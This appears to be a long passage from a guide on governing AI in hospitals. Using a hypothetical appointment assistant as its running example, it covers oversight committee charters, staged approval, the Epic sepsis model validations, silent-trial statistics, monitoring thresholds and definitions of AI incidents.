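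| Body | What it decides | Can it stop the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Strategy, budget and how much risk the organisation accepts | Yes, but it meets rarely and mostly sees summaries |
| Ethics panel | What would be right in a hard case or a new policy | No, it advises |
| Project steering group | How to deliver the system on time and within budget | It can delay the launch, and usually disbands afterwards |
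| Internal audit | Whether other people followed the rules | No, it reports what it finds |
| Reviewer of outputs | Whether one reply or booking is correct | Only that reply or booking |
| Oversight committee | Whether the organisation uses a system, and within what limits | Yes |

The board sets the committee's limits. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), from a coalition of American healthcare organisations, recommends that boards state how much autonomy an AI system may have in clinical decisions before the board must know about it. The board may also have to make some decisions itself. For example, the appointment assistant moves bookings without asking anyone, so under the Ontario model it might count as an agent and need a board resolution.

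North Country's committee grew out of a question about patient consent. In early 2025 the hospital was considering an AI scribe, and physicians asked whether patients had to agree to its use. The ethics committee recommended telling patients and obtaining their consent. It also recommended setting up a separate AI group, because the same kind of software was arriving in other departments. An ethics panel can decide what the hospital owes its patients, but someone also has to recheck the scribe after the vendor upgrades it.

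A steering group exists to launch the system, and its members will usually look good if that happens on time. Even honest members can therefore be the wrong people to ask whether the assistant should stop in its second month. Internal auditors who voted on the assistant would later have to audit their own vote under the "three lines" model that Watts and colleagues use. In that model, the people who run a system check it first, the committee challenges them, and audit or an outside adviser then examines how both did their work.

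Reviewing outputs is the role most easily mistaken for oversight, because it takes the most hours. At Intermountain Health, a summarising tool read a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and wrote that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A reviewer can correct that sentence, but someone else has to ask how often the tool makes such mistakes and whether it should keep writing summaries. WellSpan Health has staff review every interaction of its telephone assistant, which handles more than 140,000 calls a month, before giving it more autonomy. The reviewers supply the evidence for that step, but a committee should decide how much evidence is enough and when people may stop reviewing every call.

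### Writing the charter

The charter gives the committee its authority. Both the Health Sector Coordinating Council and Watts and colleagues have published model charters. The Council's model leaves the most important choice, between "decision-making" and "advisory" authority, for the hospital to fill in.

The charter should first define the committee's scope, because the committee has no say over a system that the charter leaves out. The Council's model covers AI that the hospital buys or builds, AI inside medical devices and other software, and outside tools that staff use on their own. This breadth makes sense because AI often enters a hospital without anyone buying it. North Country is moving to a new records system from Epic, and Batchelder and Dale expect it to have many more AI features by the time the hospital goes live in spring 2027. For the hospital group, the scope should also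 include new tasks for approved systems. Otherwise, the committee would never see the instruction that makes the assistant rank messages by urgency.

The committee needs members who can recognise different kinds of risk. Watts and colleagues list members from technology, clinical care, privacy, law, ethics, risk management, finance and human resources, and a frontline nurse or other health professional. They treat the privacy, ethics and risk management roles as compulsory in a hospital of any size. The Council adds patient advocates and says clinicians must have real authority over decisions that affect care. North Country deliberately mixes enthusiasts with people who had hardly used AI, and Batchelder and Dale found that the newcomers asked useful basic questions about what could go wrong.

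Nine voting members could be enough for the hospital group's committee: a physician, a nurse who handles patients' messages, a booking clerk, the privacy officer, the heads of security and patient safety, a lawyer, an ethicist and a patient. At least one member should work at each of the four hospitals. The committee needs the clerk because she will be the first to notice when fewer patients come to a clinic than its calendar shows.

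A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, should specify which roles must be present as well as how many members. If a 25-member committee needs 13 people present and decides by simple majority, seven votes can approve a system, and all seven might come from the finance and technology departments. The Council therefore requires at least one clinical, one security and one privacy representative to be present. The hospital group might require six of its nine members, including a clinician and the privacy officer. For a suspension, any three members the chair can reach by telephone should be enough.

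Watts and colleagues require members to disclose any financial interest in, or advisory role with, a vendor whose product is under review. A member with such an interest takes no part in the recommendation, and the minutes record this. The Council's model charter has no conflict-of-interest clause. Even the Ontario clause misses some cases. A physician who has spent a year persuading her colleagues to accept the assistant will find it hard to vote for switching it off, even if she owns no shares in the vendor. A charter can ask members to declare that they championed a system, and let them discuss it but not vote on it.

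The charter should name each decision the committee may take, including approval, refusal and restriction. The committee will probably use restriction most. For example, if the assistant starts misreading dates, the committee can stop it from moving appointments but still let it tell people where to park. When clinicians want a tool that worries the security team, the Council's rule is to reject it if a security weakness could endanger patients, however useful the tool is. For lesser risks, the committee must record the risk it is accepting, the other safeguards it relies on and a date for fixing the weakness. Exceptions to the hospital's AI policy must have an expiry date.

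Every system also needs a named owner. The committee meets once a month, while the head of patient services is at work every day, so the charter should require her to report results as well as problems to the committee. At North Country, each tool's "business owner" reports back to the committee after approval. The charter could also say that a system loses its approval if it has no owner. For example, the assistant would stop running if the head of patient services left and nobody took it over within two weeks.

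The reporting line determines who hears about a disagreement. A committee that reports to the executive who buys the software has to send its criticism through the person it is criticising. The Council recommends that in large hospitals the committee report directly to the board or a board committee, with a structured report at least every quarter. That report covers incidents, near misses and how many systems depend on the same underlying model, which no single system owner would notice. Watts and colleagues have their committee report to the chief executive but require management to notify the board of serious incidents within 48 hours.

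Surprisingly, neither model charter lists a power to suspend a system at once. The Council's guide does describe switching systems off, but in a separate incident plan that puts the head of security or a security director in command. That arrangement suits a break-in better than a nurse's suspicion that the assistant is missing urgent messages. The hospital group's charter should let the system owner, the chief nurse or the manager on call suspend the assistant on their own authority, at any hour and without proof. Whoever does so should tell the committee's chair the same day, and the committee should meet within two working days to decide whether the suspension stands. So that people are willing to use this power, the charter should also protect anyone who suspends the assistant in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

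A department that loses a tool must be able to appeal, and so must a nurse whose warning the committee dismissed. The Council lets the heads of security, medicine and privacy each take an unresolved disagreement to the organisation's leaders. The hospital group could extend that right to system owners and to anyone who reported a fault, and set a deadline for answering them. The assistant should stay off while an appeal against its suspension is pending, because otherwise filing an appeal could undo the suspension.

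### Where the foundation and the vendor may sit

The foundation and the vendor both have good reasons to attend the committee's meetings. The vendor knows how the assistant works and what has gone wrong at other hospitals, and the foundation needs to know whether its deadline is causing trouble. If the committee excluded them, it would make decisions with less information.

The vendor and the foundation should still not vote on suspending the assistant. Suspension can cost the vendor income and a reference customer, and it can leave the foundation with a grant that missed its target. Early evidence for stopping a system is usually unclear, perhaps three odd bookings and an uneasy nurse, and people with something to lose will tend to want more evidence before they act, even if they wish patients no harm.

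The vendor may be the only one who can tell a real fault from a coincidence, which is a reason to hear from it before the decision. The hospital group can do that without giving it a vote. The vendor presents its evidence, answers questions and leaves before members discuss the matter. The foundation can have a standing seat as an observer and receive the committee's reports, but it should also leave before the discussion, because its presence alone could influence people who hope for another grant. The model developer will rarely attend, so the committee should send it written questions through the vendor.

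When a hospital builds its own system, as Saint-Luc did in Brussels, its employees are the producers. A hospital that develops tools jointly with its suppliers, as WellSpan does, has a similar stake in the product. The people who built the assistant should then follow the rule for vendors by explaining the system, answering questions and leaving before the vote.

### Several organisations, one system

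The four hospitals belong to one group, so one committee can govern them all. But suppose two independent clinics nearby want to use the same assistant, because their patients have scans at the group's hospitals and a shared calendar would save everyone work. The group's committee has no authority over the clinics, and three committees could give the assistant three sets of instructions.

A joint committee solves this if each organisation delegates the same written powers over the shared system to it. Each board has to pass its own resolution and remains answerable for its own patients. Voting is the difficult part, because the group has far more patients than the clinics and will want more votes. That is reasonable for dividing costs, but if it applied to suspension, a clinic could never stop an assistant that was failing its patients. It is better to let any organisation stop the assistant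 for its own patients, and to require all three to agree before the assistant takes on a new task. The drawback is that one clinic can block an improvement that would help everyone.

A clinic's right to stop the assistant on its own also depends on the software. If the vendor can't disconnect one clinic without shutting down the shared calendar, one clinic's decision will stop the assistant everywhere. Before they sign, the organisations should find out whether the vendor can disconnect clinics separately, and agree on who will answer the messages if the assistant is stopped.

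The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls for institutions that train a model together to test it at each site on that site's own patients, and to agree on data, liability for failures, and what happens to the data when a member leaves. Organisations that only share a finished system need much the same testing and agreement. They should also make one member responsible for daily monitoring, to avoid repeating the mistake of Anthropic and its contractor, neither of which checked for an open connection.

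### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The best-known AI guidance for American hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission is a non-profit that accredits many of these hospitals, and CHAI works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Governance is the first of the guidance's seven elements, which also include monitoring and the voluntary reporting of safety events. *RUAIH* recommends that a hospital have a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and regularly update its board on how it uses AI and with what results.

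The guidance covers scheduling and communication with patients, so it would apply to the appointment assistant even though the assistant gives no medical advice. A hospital can use its existing quality or safety committees instead of creating a separate team. Intermountain, which has 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, with cross-functional teams to approve and carry out projects. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals with fewer than 200 beds to use an existing committee until they have, for instance, five AI systems or one high-risk system.

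The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is less clear about a committee's powers. Its governance element includes a role for the governance structure in selecting systems, managing risk and overseeing use, but does not mention authority to suspend anything. A hospital could therefore follow the guidance even if its committee can only advise.

Hospitals face few consequences for ignoring the guidance. The commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. It adds that the guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals but could plausibly affect their liability. For example, the family of a patient harmed by an unmonitored system might cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

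In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certificate's five areas as governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with training. CHAI published more detailed playbooks at about the same time, after consulting over 100 healthcare organisations. The playbooks include material on oversight committees, and the law firm Hooper Lundy describes them as a practical framework for hospitals that want the certificate.

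The certificate applies to the organisation and, according to the trade magazine 24x7, does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital can therefore still be running a poor assistant, and a buyer learns very little about a product from a vendor's advertising of its certified customers. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn a certificate. Its announcement lists what the assessors examined, including oversight, privacy and staff training, but gives no figures on systems refused or suspended, or on harm to patients.

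### Federal agencies and AI laboratories

The White House budget office gave US federal agencies firmer instructions in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It told large agencies to set up AI governance boards chaired by their second-in-command, and told agencies to stop using any "high-impact" system that failed to meet minimum practices, such as testing before use and monitoring afterwards. The stop rule matters more for hospitals than the board's composition, because a committee that has agreed in advance when to stop using a system doesn't have to find the courage to decide when a problem arises. However, an agency's chief AI officer, whose job also included promoting AI, could waive a practice in writing.

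AI laboratories also have safety committees, but these belong to the producer. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay the release of a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Such a committee may be independent of the managers who want to launch, but its members are still directors of an organisation that gains from the launch. The voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 would spread this arrangement. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

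An AI laboratory's oversight committee can keep a dangerous model off the market, which no hospital can do, but it can't judge how the model handles a short message from a patient in a particular town. It could properly approve a new version that is safer for most users but worse at noticing when a patient who asks to rebook an appointment also mentions a tight chest.

### When a committee approves and nobody watches

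A common complaint is that committees deliberate but nobody is responsible for the result. AI Health Pulse, a consultant's newsletter, gives the example of a health system whose committee meets every quarter to review projects and vendors. Eighteen months later, a clinical tool produces wrong risk scores for several weeks before anybody notices. The committee had approved tools, but none of its members was assigned to monitor them afterwards. The newsletter doesn't name the health system, so the example illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

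Committees that only approve tools are rightly criticised. They come about easily because a proposal has a sponsor, a form and a deadline, while nothing prompts a committee to review a tool that is slowly getting worse. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HAIRA, a scale that rates a hospital's governance from level 1 to level 5. To reach level 3, a hospital needs a named body with the right to make decisions, its own documented tests, including tests for differences between groups of patients, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital's weakest area sets its overall level, so one with an excellent committee but no monitoring stays at level 2.

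The system owner should do the monitoring rather than the committee, because ten busy people sharing a daily task are likely to neglect it. The committee should ensure that she can't stop without anyone noticing, which it can do by letting approvals lapse. If the monthly results from the daily sample of messages don't arrive by an agreed date, the assistant loses its permission to move appointments until they do. The deadline could tempt an overworked owner to send in numbers she hasn't looked at, so a committee member should occasionally read some of the messages himself.

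The committee also has to take responsibility for its decisions. When the assistant fails, the committee should examine what it knew when it approved the assistant and which warnings it accepted. Someone outside the committee, such as an internal auditor, should lead that part of the review.

### Frequent updates and monthly meetings

The other complaint, plainly true of some committees, is that they are too slow for software that changes constantly. Watts and colleagues ask for a meeting at least every quarter, with extra ones for urgent proposals. An update that arrives the day after a quarterly meeting could wait 13 weeks for the next one. The hospital group hopes its contract will require 30 days' notice of a new version, so the version would often change before a quarterly committee could discuss it. Even the monthly meetings that the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends leave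 almost no time for testing.

Some hospitals have tried to speed up review. Intermountain's teams aim to get from an idea to a decision in 30 days, although this is a target, not a measured result. North Country has a fast track for administrative tools that aren't used for diagnosis, decision support or other direct care decisions. Sorting tools this way can miss clinical risks, because a tool like the appointment assistant looks administrative on a request form but could, at worst, cause a heart attack to be missed.

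The committee can decide in advance how updates will be approved by agreeing on a set of test messages, a minimum score and a list of failures that it will not accept. The system owner may then accept any new version that passes, and tells the committee at its next meeting. The committee remains accountable for these approvals because it wrote the rule. A version goes to the full committee if it fails or changes what the assistant is allowed to do. So does a version with a sudden improvement like Hyperscribe's, because a jump that large means that the product has changed enough to need another review.

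Even a faster committee would not know if the vendor changed the assistant without telling anyone, so the remedies for that are contract terms and daily monitoring. A committee's slowness matters much less when one person can stop a system at once, because the delay then mostly affects improvements, which can usually wait a month.

### Evidence that committees reduce harm

There is little evidence that oversight committees reduce harm, and none of the work described above measures this directly. Hussein and colleagues come closest to surveying the field. Their abstract refers to 35 frameworks for AI in healthcare, but their results describe 29 articles, and their account of the search supports the smaller number. They started with 2,351 articles and kept those that offered guidelines, a checklist or a framework covering several aspects of adoption. These articles repeatedly recommended a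 governing body with varied members.

The review collected recommendations and did not compare outcomes, so it shows that many experts recommend committees but not that hospitals with committees harm fewer patients. The experts are also not fully independent of one another, since one of the 29 sources is guidance that CHAI developed with the Joint Commission. HAIRA's levels are the researchers' own proposal, based on those recommendations.

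*Designing AI governance structures*, a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, states that organisations with mature governance report faster adoption, fewer failed projects and more confidence among stakeholders. These results are self-reported, and the committee may not have caused them, since organisations with money and skilled staff can probably afford both a good committee and good software. The number of failed projects also doesn't measure harm, such as injuries to patients, and it may rise when a committee stops a dangerous system.

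Counting incidents has a similar problem. A hospital that sets up a committee and encourages nurses to speak up will probably record more incidents in the first year, even if patients are safer. The time from the start of a fault until someone stops the system would be a better measure. The hospital group could learn from its own rollout if the four hospitals started at different times under the same rules, or if it planted harmless errors in test bookings and timed how long staff took to notice them. Four hospitals are too few to prove that committees work in general, but the group would find out whether its own committee takes an hour or a week to stop the assistant.

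## How a committee admits a system in stages

Staged approval increases the assistant's influence over patients' care one step at a time, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. With a single vote, the committee would have to decide before the assistant had handled any messages from the group's own patients.

Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, proposes settling the same points for every part of the process: who answers for it, what they have to do, which document they produce, and what stops the rollout. This is one clinician's viewpoint and not a tested method, but it makes a useful template. For the hospital group it could look like this, with the third column naming whoever must sign before the assistant moves on:

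| Stage | Evidence required | Who signs | What sends the assistant back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Purpose, users, vendor, version, data it can reach | System owner | No named owner, or a use missing from the entry |
| Risk tier | Worst plausible harm and its likelihood | A committee member from another department | A new task or permission |
| Producer's evidence | Test results, the patients behind them, known failures | Privacy officer, head of security and a clinician | The vendor withholds results or tested very different patients |
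| Local validation | Results on the group's own past messages | System owner and a committee member | Missed emergencies, or clearly worse results for some patients |
| Silent trial | Results on live messages with one fixed version | Committee | Too many misses, or a new version during the trial |
| Limited use | Nurses' corrections and response times, with a nurse reading every message | Committee | A crossed threshold, or nurses who can't keep up |
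| Routine use | Enough urgent messages to justify less review, and a rehearsed fallback | Committee, for a fixed period | Missing monthly results, a material change or an incident |

Because the system owner wants the assistant to work, she rarely signs off on it alone. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that, where possible, nobody sit on both the team that deploys a tool and the team that reviews it.

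### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health, a university hospital system in North Carolina, was early to use such stages. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) described its process, called ABCDS Oversight, which covered 52 models at publication, according to Hussein and colleagues. A model had to pass checkpoints between development and everyday use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a review, describes four phases, of which the first includes tests on past data and the second is a silent evaluation on current patients.

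Later checkpoints require more practical evidence. For a tool about to go live, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) lists results from a small, representative group of patients, an updated risk analysis, training materials, a monitoring plan, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool. After launch, the team reports back on how the tool performs, how it affects care and whether staff use it.

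The process still exists but has moved. Duke AI Health housed it from 2021 until Duke launched a dedicated AI Evaluation and Governance Program in 2024, according to the centre's *Duke Health Evaluation & Governance Group Resources Now Available at New Website* (2025). Duke Health now describes a registry, with checkpoints that start at development or purchase and continue through monitoring. Joyce and colleagues report that each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, and that dashboards show problems by tool and location. According to Wicklund's *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (2025), Duke was investing in roughly 80 AI products by April 2025, although that count may not be comparable with the 52 models.

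These accounts come mostly from people who run the process (Economou directs the programme), and they don't show that patients came to less harm or how often a checkpoint stopped anything. UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee* gives a count for a similar body in California, which had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some only on condition that a pilot succeeded.

### Risk tiers and fast tracks

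A risk tier determines how much evidence a system needs. Joyce and colleagues base it on how badly a fault could hurt a patient and how likely that harm is. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checkpoint 1* (2024) takes its levels from an international framework for medical software, which bases them on how serious the patient's condition is and how strongly the software influences the decision.

The tier should depend on the task, because one product can do both harmless and dangerous things. Telling a patient where to park is low-risk, moving an appointment is riskier, and deciding whether a nurse sees a message is high-risk. Launching only the parking answers first would still involve the high-risk task, because the assistant can answer a parking question safely only if it recognises that the message contains nothing else. A menu with no space for free text would avoid this problem, but it probably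 wouldn't need AI.

Fast tracks save committees from spending a month on tools that can do little damage. Duke's readiness checklist is its fast-track version. It requires brief summaries and a check on a small group of patients, but keeps the monitoring plan and the retirement criteria. That seems the right way to shorten a review. Bryan Health, another American health system, has five specialist groups, each with 12 questions, and a central workgroup decides whether a proposal needs all five. According to Joyce and colleagues, Bryan was still working out how to oversee tools after their launch.

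Eric Poon, Duke's chief health information officer, told Wicklund, "We don't ask for a mountain of evidence up front." He would rather have projects fail early and often. That is sensible as long as failure does little harm, as in a silent trial. The hospital group could let the system owner admit low-tier tools after the first three stages and a short period of limited use, provided that any committee member can call for the full process and that a tool loses its fast-track approval when it gains a new task.

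### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital can learn little from a vendor's test results about how a system will perform on its own patients, even when those results are honest. The best-known example is a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, the records software supplier, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

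*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

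At the alert setting the team examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught the other 843, so about one in eight alerts was correct. Only 183 of those correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after the clinician intervened, because a warning is of little use once treatment has begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong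 and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. A committee reviewing a producer's evidence therefore has to ask how the producer defined success as well as how often the system succeeded.

One university hospital may not have been typical, and results varied widely elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of the first model, so some hospitals got the performance Epic had promised, while at least one got results slightly worse than guessing.

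The 2021 figures don't describe Epic's current product, a second version released in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures this time, and the new version beat the old one at every site. However, in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original, and 95 were using the new version.

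The better model still needs local testing. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold. All four sites had tuned the model before launch, so the study doesn't show how it performs untuned. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

### Local validation and the silent trial

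For local validation, the hospital group runs the assistant on messages that its nurses have already handled. This is quick, harms nobody and can be repeated to see whether the answers vary. But emergencies are marked in the old records only if somebody recognised them.

A silent trial avoids that weakness if people read every live message carefully. Silent testing is among the common recommendations that Hussein and colleagues collected, but the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites research showing that hospitals and researchers use the term loosely and have no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, so the committee has to write its own rules. Two nurses could label each message as urgent or routine without seeing the assistant's answer, and a physician could settle disagreements. They should label each message the day it arrives, so that someone can phone the patient if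 they find an emergency the regular staff overlooked. The vendor must keep the assistant's version fixed throughout the trial.

Even a careful silent trial leaves some things untested. If the assistant needs to ask the patient a question, it gets no answer. It can move appointments only in a copy of the calendar. The trial also can't show how nurses behave once they start to trust the assistant.

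### What 2,000 messages can show

Suppose the silent trial covers 2,000 messages, 2% of them urgent, and the assistant sends all 40 urgent messages to a nurse. Forty messages are too few to establish that its miss rate is zero.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all 40 emergencies is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The exact bound is 7.2%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, gives 7.5%. An assistant that misses one emergency in twenty would still catch all 40 about one time in eight.

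To show a miss rate below 1%, the group needs about 300 urgent messages (3/0.01) with no misses. If 2% of messages are urgent, that means 15,000 messages in all. If the group receives 1,000 messages a week, the first trial takes two weeks and the larger one fifteen. At that volume, about 1,040 urgent messages arrive each year. A miss rate of 7.5% would mean missing 78 of them, and a rate of 1% would mean missing about ten.

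The bound holds only if the messages in the trial resemble later ones and are independent of one another, which three messages from the same worried patient are not. It also applies only to patients on average. If 30 of the 300 urgent messages are in Turkish, a perfect result still leaves a bound of 10% for Turkish speakers, so a nurse should keep reading their messages for longer than the others.

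A perfect result would be surprising, because GPT-5.5 missed most of the hazards in the Medicaid patients' messages. If the assistant misses one of the 40, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 11%.

### Deciding before the answer is certain

The committee can allow limited use after two clean weeks rather than fifteen, because a nurse still reads every message the same day and will probably catch a miss within hours. Two clean weeks aren't enough to let the assistant handle messages that no nurse sees.

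Limited use then supplies the missing evidence, adding about 20 urgent messages a week, so the group has its 300 after another 13 weeks. For these to count, the nurse must sort each message before she sees how the assistant sorted it. Joyce and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and a nurse who sees the label "routine" first may agree with it too easily. She also needs enough time. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, point out that a right to override a system is not enough if staffing or time pressure makes critical review unrealistic.

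The committee should decide beforehand how it will treat a miss. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.3%, well below the 1% limit, would still miss at least one of 300 urgent messages more often than not, so a rule that allows no misses would reject many good systems. If the committee allows one miss, it needs about 475 urgent messages to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. It can plan for that number from the start, but it shouldn't check the results every Friday and stop as soon as they are good enough, because the 95% bound no longer holds if the results determine when the committee stops.

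The 1% limit is a judgment about how much risk patients should bear in return for faster answers, not a statistical result. The committee can compare it with, among other things, the share of urgent messages that staff miss now. If the two nurses find that regular staff overlook 3%, insisting on 1% could keep out a system that misses fewer than staff do. However, the estimate for staff is based on the same few urgent messages and is just as uncertain. When the figures are this close, keeping the nurse in place for another month is usually a less serious mistake than removing the nurse too soon.

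### Setting monitoring thresholds before launch

Joyce and colleagues want the deploying team to define safety measures and thresholds before launch, along with a plan for pausing the tool and doing its work another way. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because, after launch, everyone involved has a reason to explain away bad results.

Counting missed emergencies in the system owner's daily sample is too slow a measure, although it is the obvious one. If 2% of messages are urgent and the assistant misses 1% of those, it misses one emergency in every 5,000 messages. A sample of 50 a day will find one roughly every hundred days. If an update made the assistant ten times worse, the sample would still take about ten days on average to find the first miss.

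The group also needs faster signals. It can store the 300 urgent messages from the trial, with names removed, and run them through the assistant every night. If the miss rate rose to 10%, about 30 misses would appear by morning. The stored messages will slowly go out of date. The vendor should not have a copy, since it could tune the assistant to them.

The share of messages that the assistant sends to nurses is another quick signal. Suppose it normally sends 60 out of 1,000 a week. Chance alone will rarely take that number below 40 or above 80, so a drop to 30 needs an explanation even if nobody has complained. A rise to 120 is also a problem, because nurses who get twice as many messages as usual may begin to skim them.

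Every threshold needs an action and a person with the authority to take it. For example, the committee could authorise the system owner to return the assistant to limited use the same day after one confirmed missed emergency, or after more than three misses in the nightly test. The limit of three is a guess, and the committee should revise it after a few months of results, but not in the week when the assistant exceeds it.

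### Which changes need new approval

A change is material if the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Ngwu's list includes new versions, altered data feeds, new devices, different patients and redesigned workflows. In its checklist, Duke asks teams to document changes to a model's inputs, interface or alert threshold, or to the decisions it supports, because these changes might affect the model's regulatory status.

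This is broader than the AI Act's "substantial modification", and it includes changes the hospital itself makes. The committee approved the assistant assuming that someone would read its alerts. If the group stops having a nurse on duty at weekends, a correctly flagged message may wait until Monday, even though the software hasn't changed.

The response can be proportionate to the change. A corrected parking address needs only a line in the inventory. After a new model version, new instructions from the vendor or the addition of a new clinic, the assistant should go through local validation again and usually a short silent trial. Any reduction in human review should go to the full committee, as new permissions and tasks already do. *Beyond overall accuracy*, which concerns software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, recommends keeping a way to return to the previous version and, ideally,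 running the update silently beside it.

If a committee compares each version only with the one before it, ten small declines can add up to a bad system. *AEGIS*, a framework for medical AI that changes after approval, therefore sets a minimum level of performance and also compares every version with a fixed reference. Clinicians review any version that meets the minimum but performs worse than the reference. The hospital group could use the version that passed its first trial as its reference.

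### The cost for small organisations

At one minute a message, labelling 15,000 messages takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of a nurse's working time, and a second reader doubles that time. A group of four hospitals can spare that time. But a clinic that receives 100 messages a week, two of them urgent, would need almost three years to collect 300 urgent ones, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic hospitals with specialist staff.

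Small organisations can share the work. The two independent clinics that want to use the group's assistant could add their messages to the group's trial. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a programme that gives technical help to American clinics serving poorer patients. However, one site's results may not apply at another, as the different alert settings at Michigan and Emory show. A clinic that relies on a neighbour's trial should still run a few hundred of its own messages through the assistant. This can reveal gross failures, though it won't prove that the assistant is safe.

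*Beyond overall accuracy* suggests a smaller set of measures for poorer settings: a version log, monitoring of the number of referrals, periodic checks on a random sample, and agreed triggers for raising the alarm. A clinic could do all of this with a spreadsheet.

The clinic could also keep the assistant at limited use permanently. A nurse can read 100 messages a week in less than two hours, so the clinic would save little by ending her review, and it can't afford the trial needed to justify that change. Before buying the assistant, the clinic should ask whether it would still be worth the price if a nurse kept reading every message.

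## What counts as an incident

At the end of the first year, the hospital group's board asks how many incidents the appointment assistant has had. An honest answer could be none, five or several hundred, depending on how "incident" is defined.

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the assistant reschedules the patient with the tight chest and he has a heart attack before his new appointment, that is an incident. If a nurse reads his message in time and phones him, it is a near miss. If the group has no nurse on duty at weekends to read such messages, that is a hazard, even in a week when nobody sends one. Laws and databases define these terms differently.

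### Four definitions

Several later schemes build on the OECD's definitions, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events that causes harm, directly or indirectly, through the way people develop or use AI systems or because a system malfunctions. The harm has to be of at least one of four kinds:

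- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property, and the definition sets no minimum. The definition of an AI hazard uses the same wording, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so its definition of a hazard is broader than the one used here.

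The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, including near misses. Its editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". They write "alleged" because they don't independently check every claim in their sources. They call a harm that hasn't happened yet, or that nobody has detected, an "issue".

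The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident". The definition covers four harms similar to the OECD's, most with a higher threshold: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets serious harm to health fairly broadly, saying it can include a hospital stay, temporary loss of a bodily function, or treatment to prevent such a loss. The reporting duty in the Act's *Article 73* applies only to high-risk systems, and for those that are medical devices it covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

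California's law on the largest AI models, SB 53, is narrower still. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it might cover the developer of the assistant's underlying model but not the vendor or the hospital group. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a collection of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

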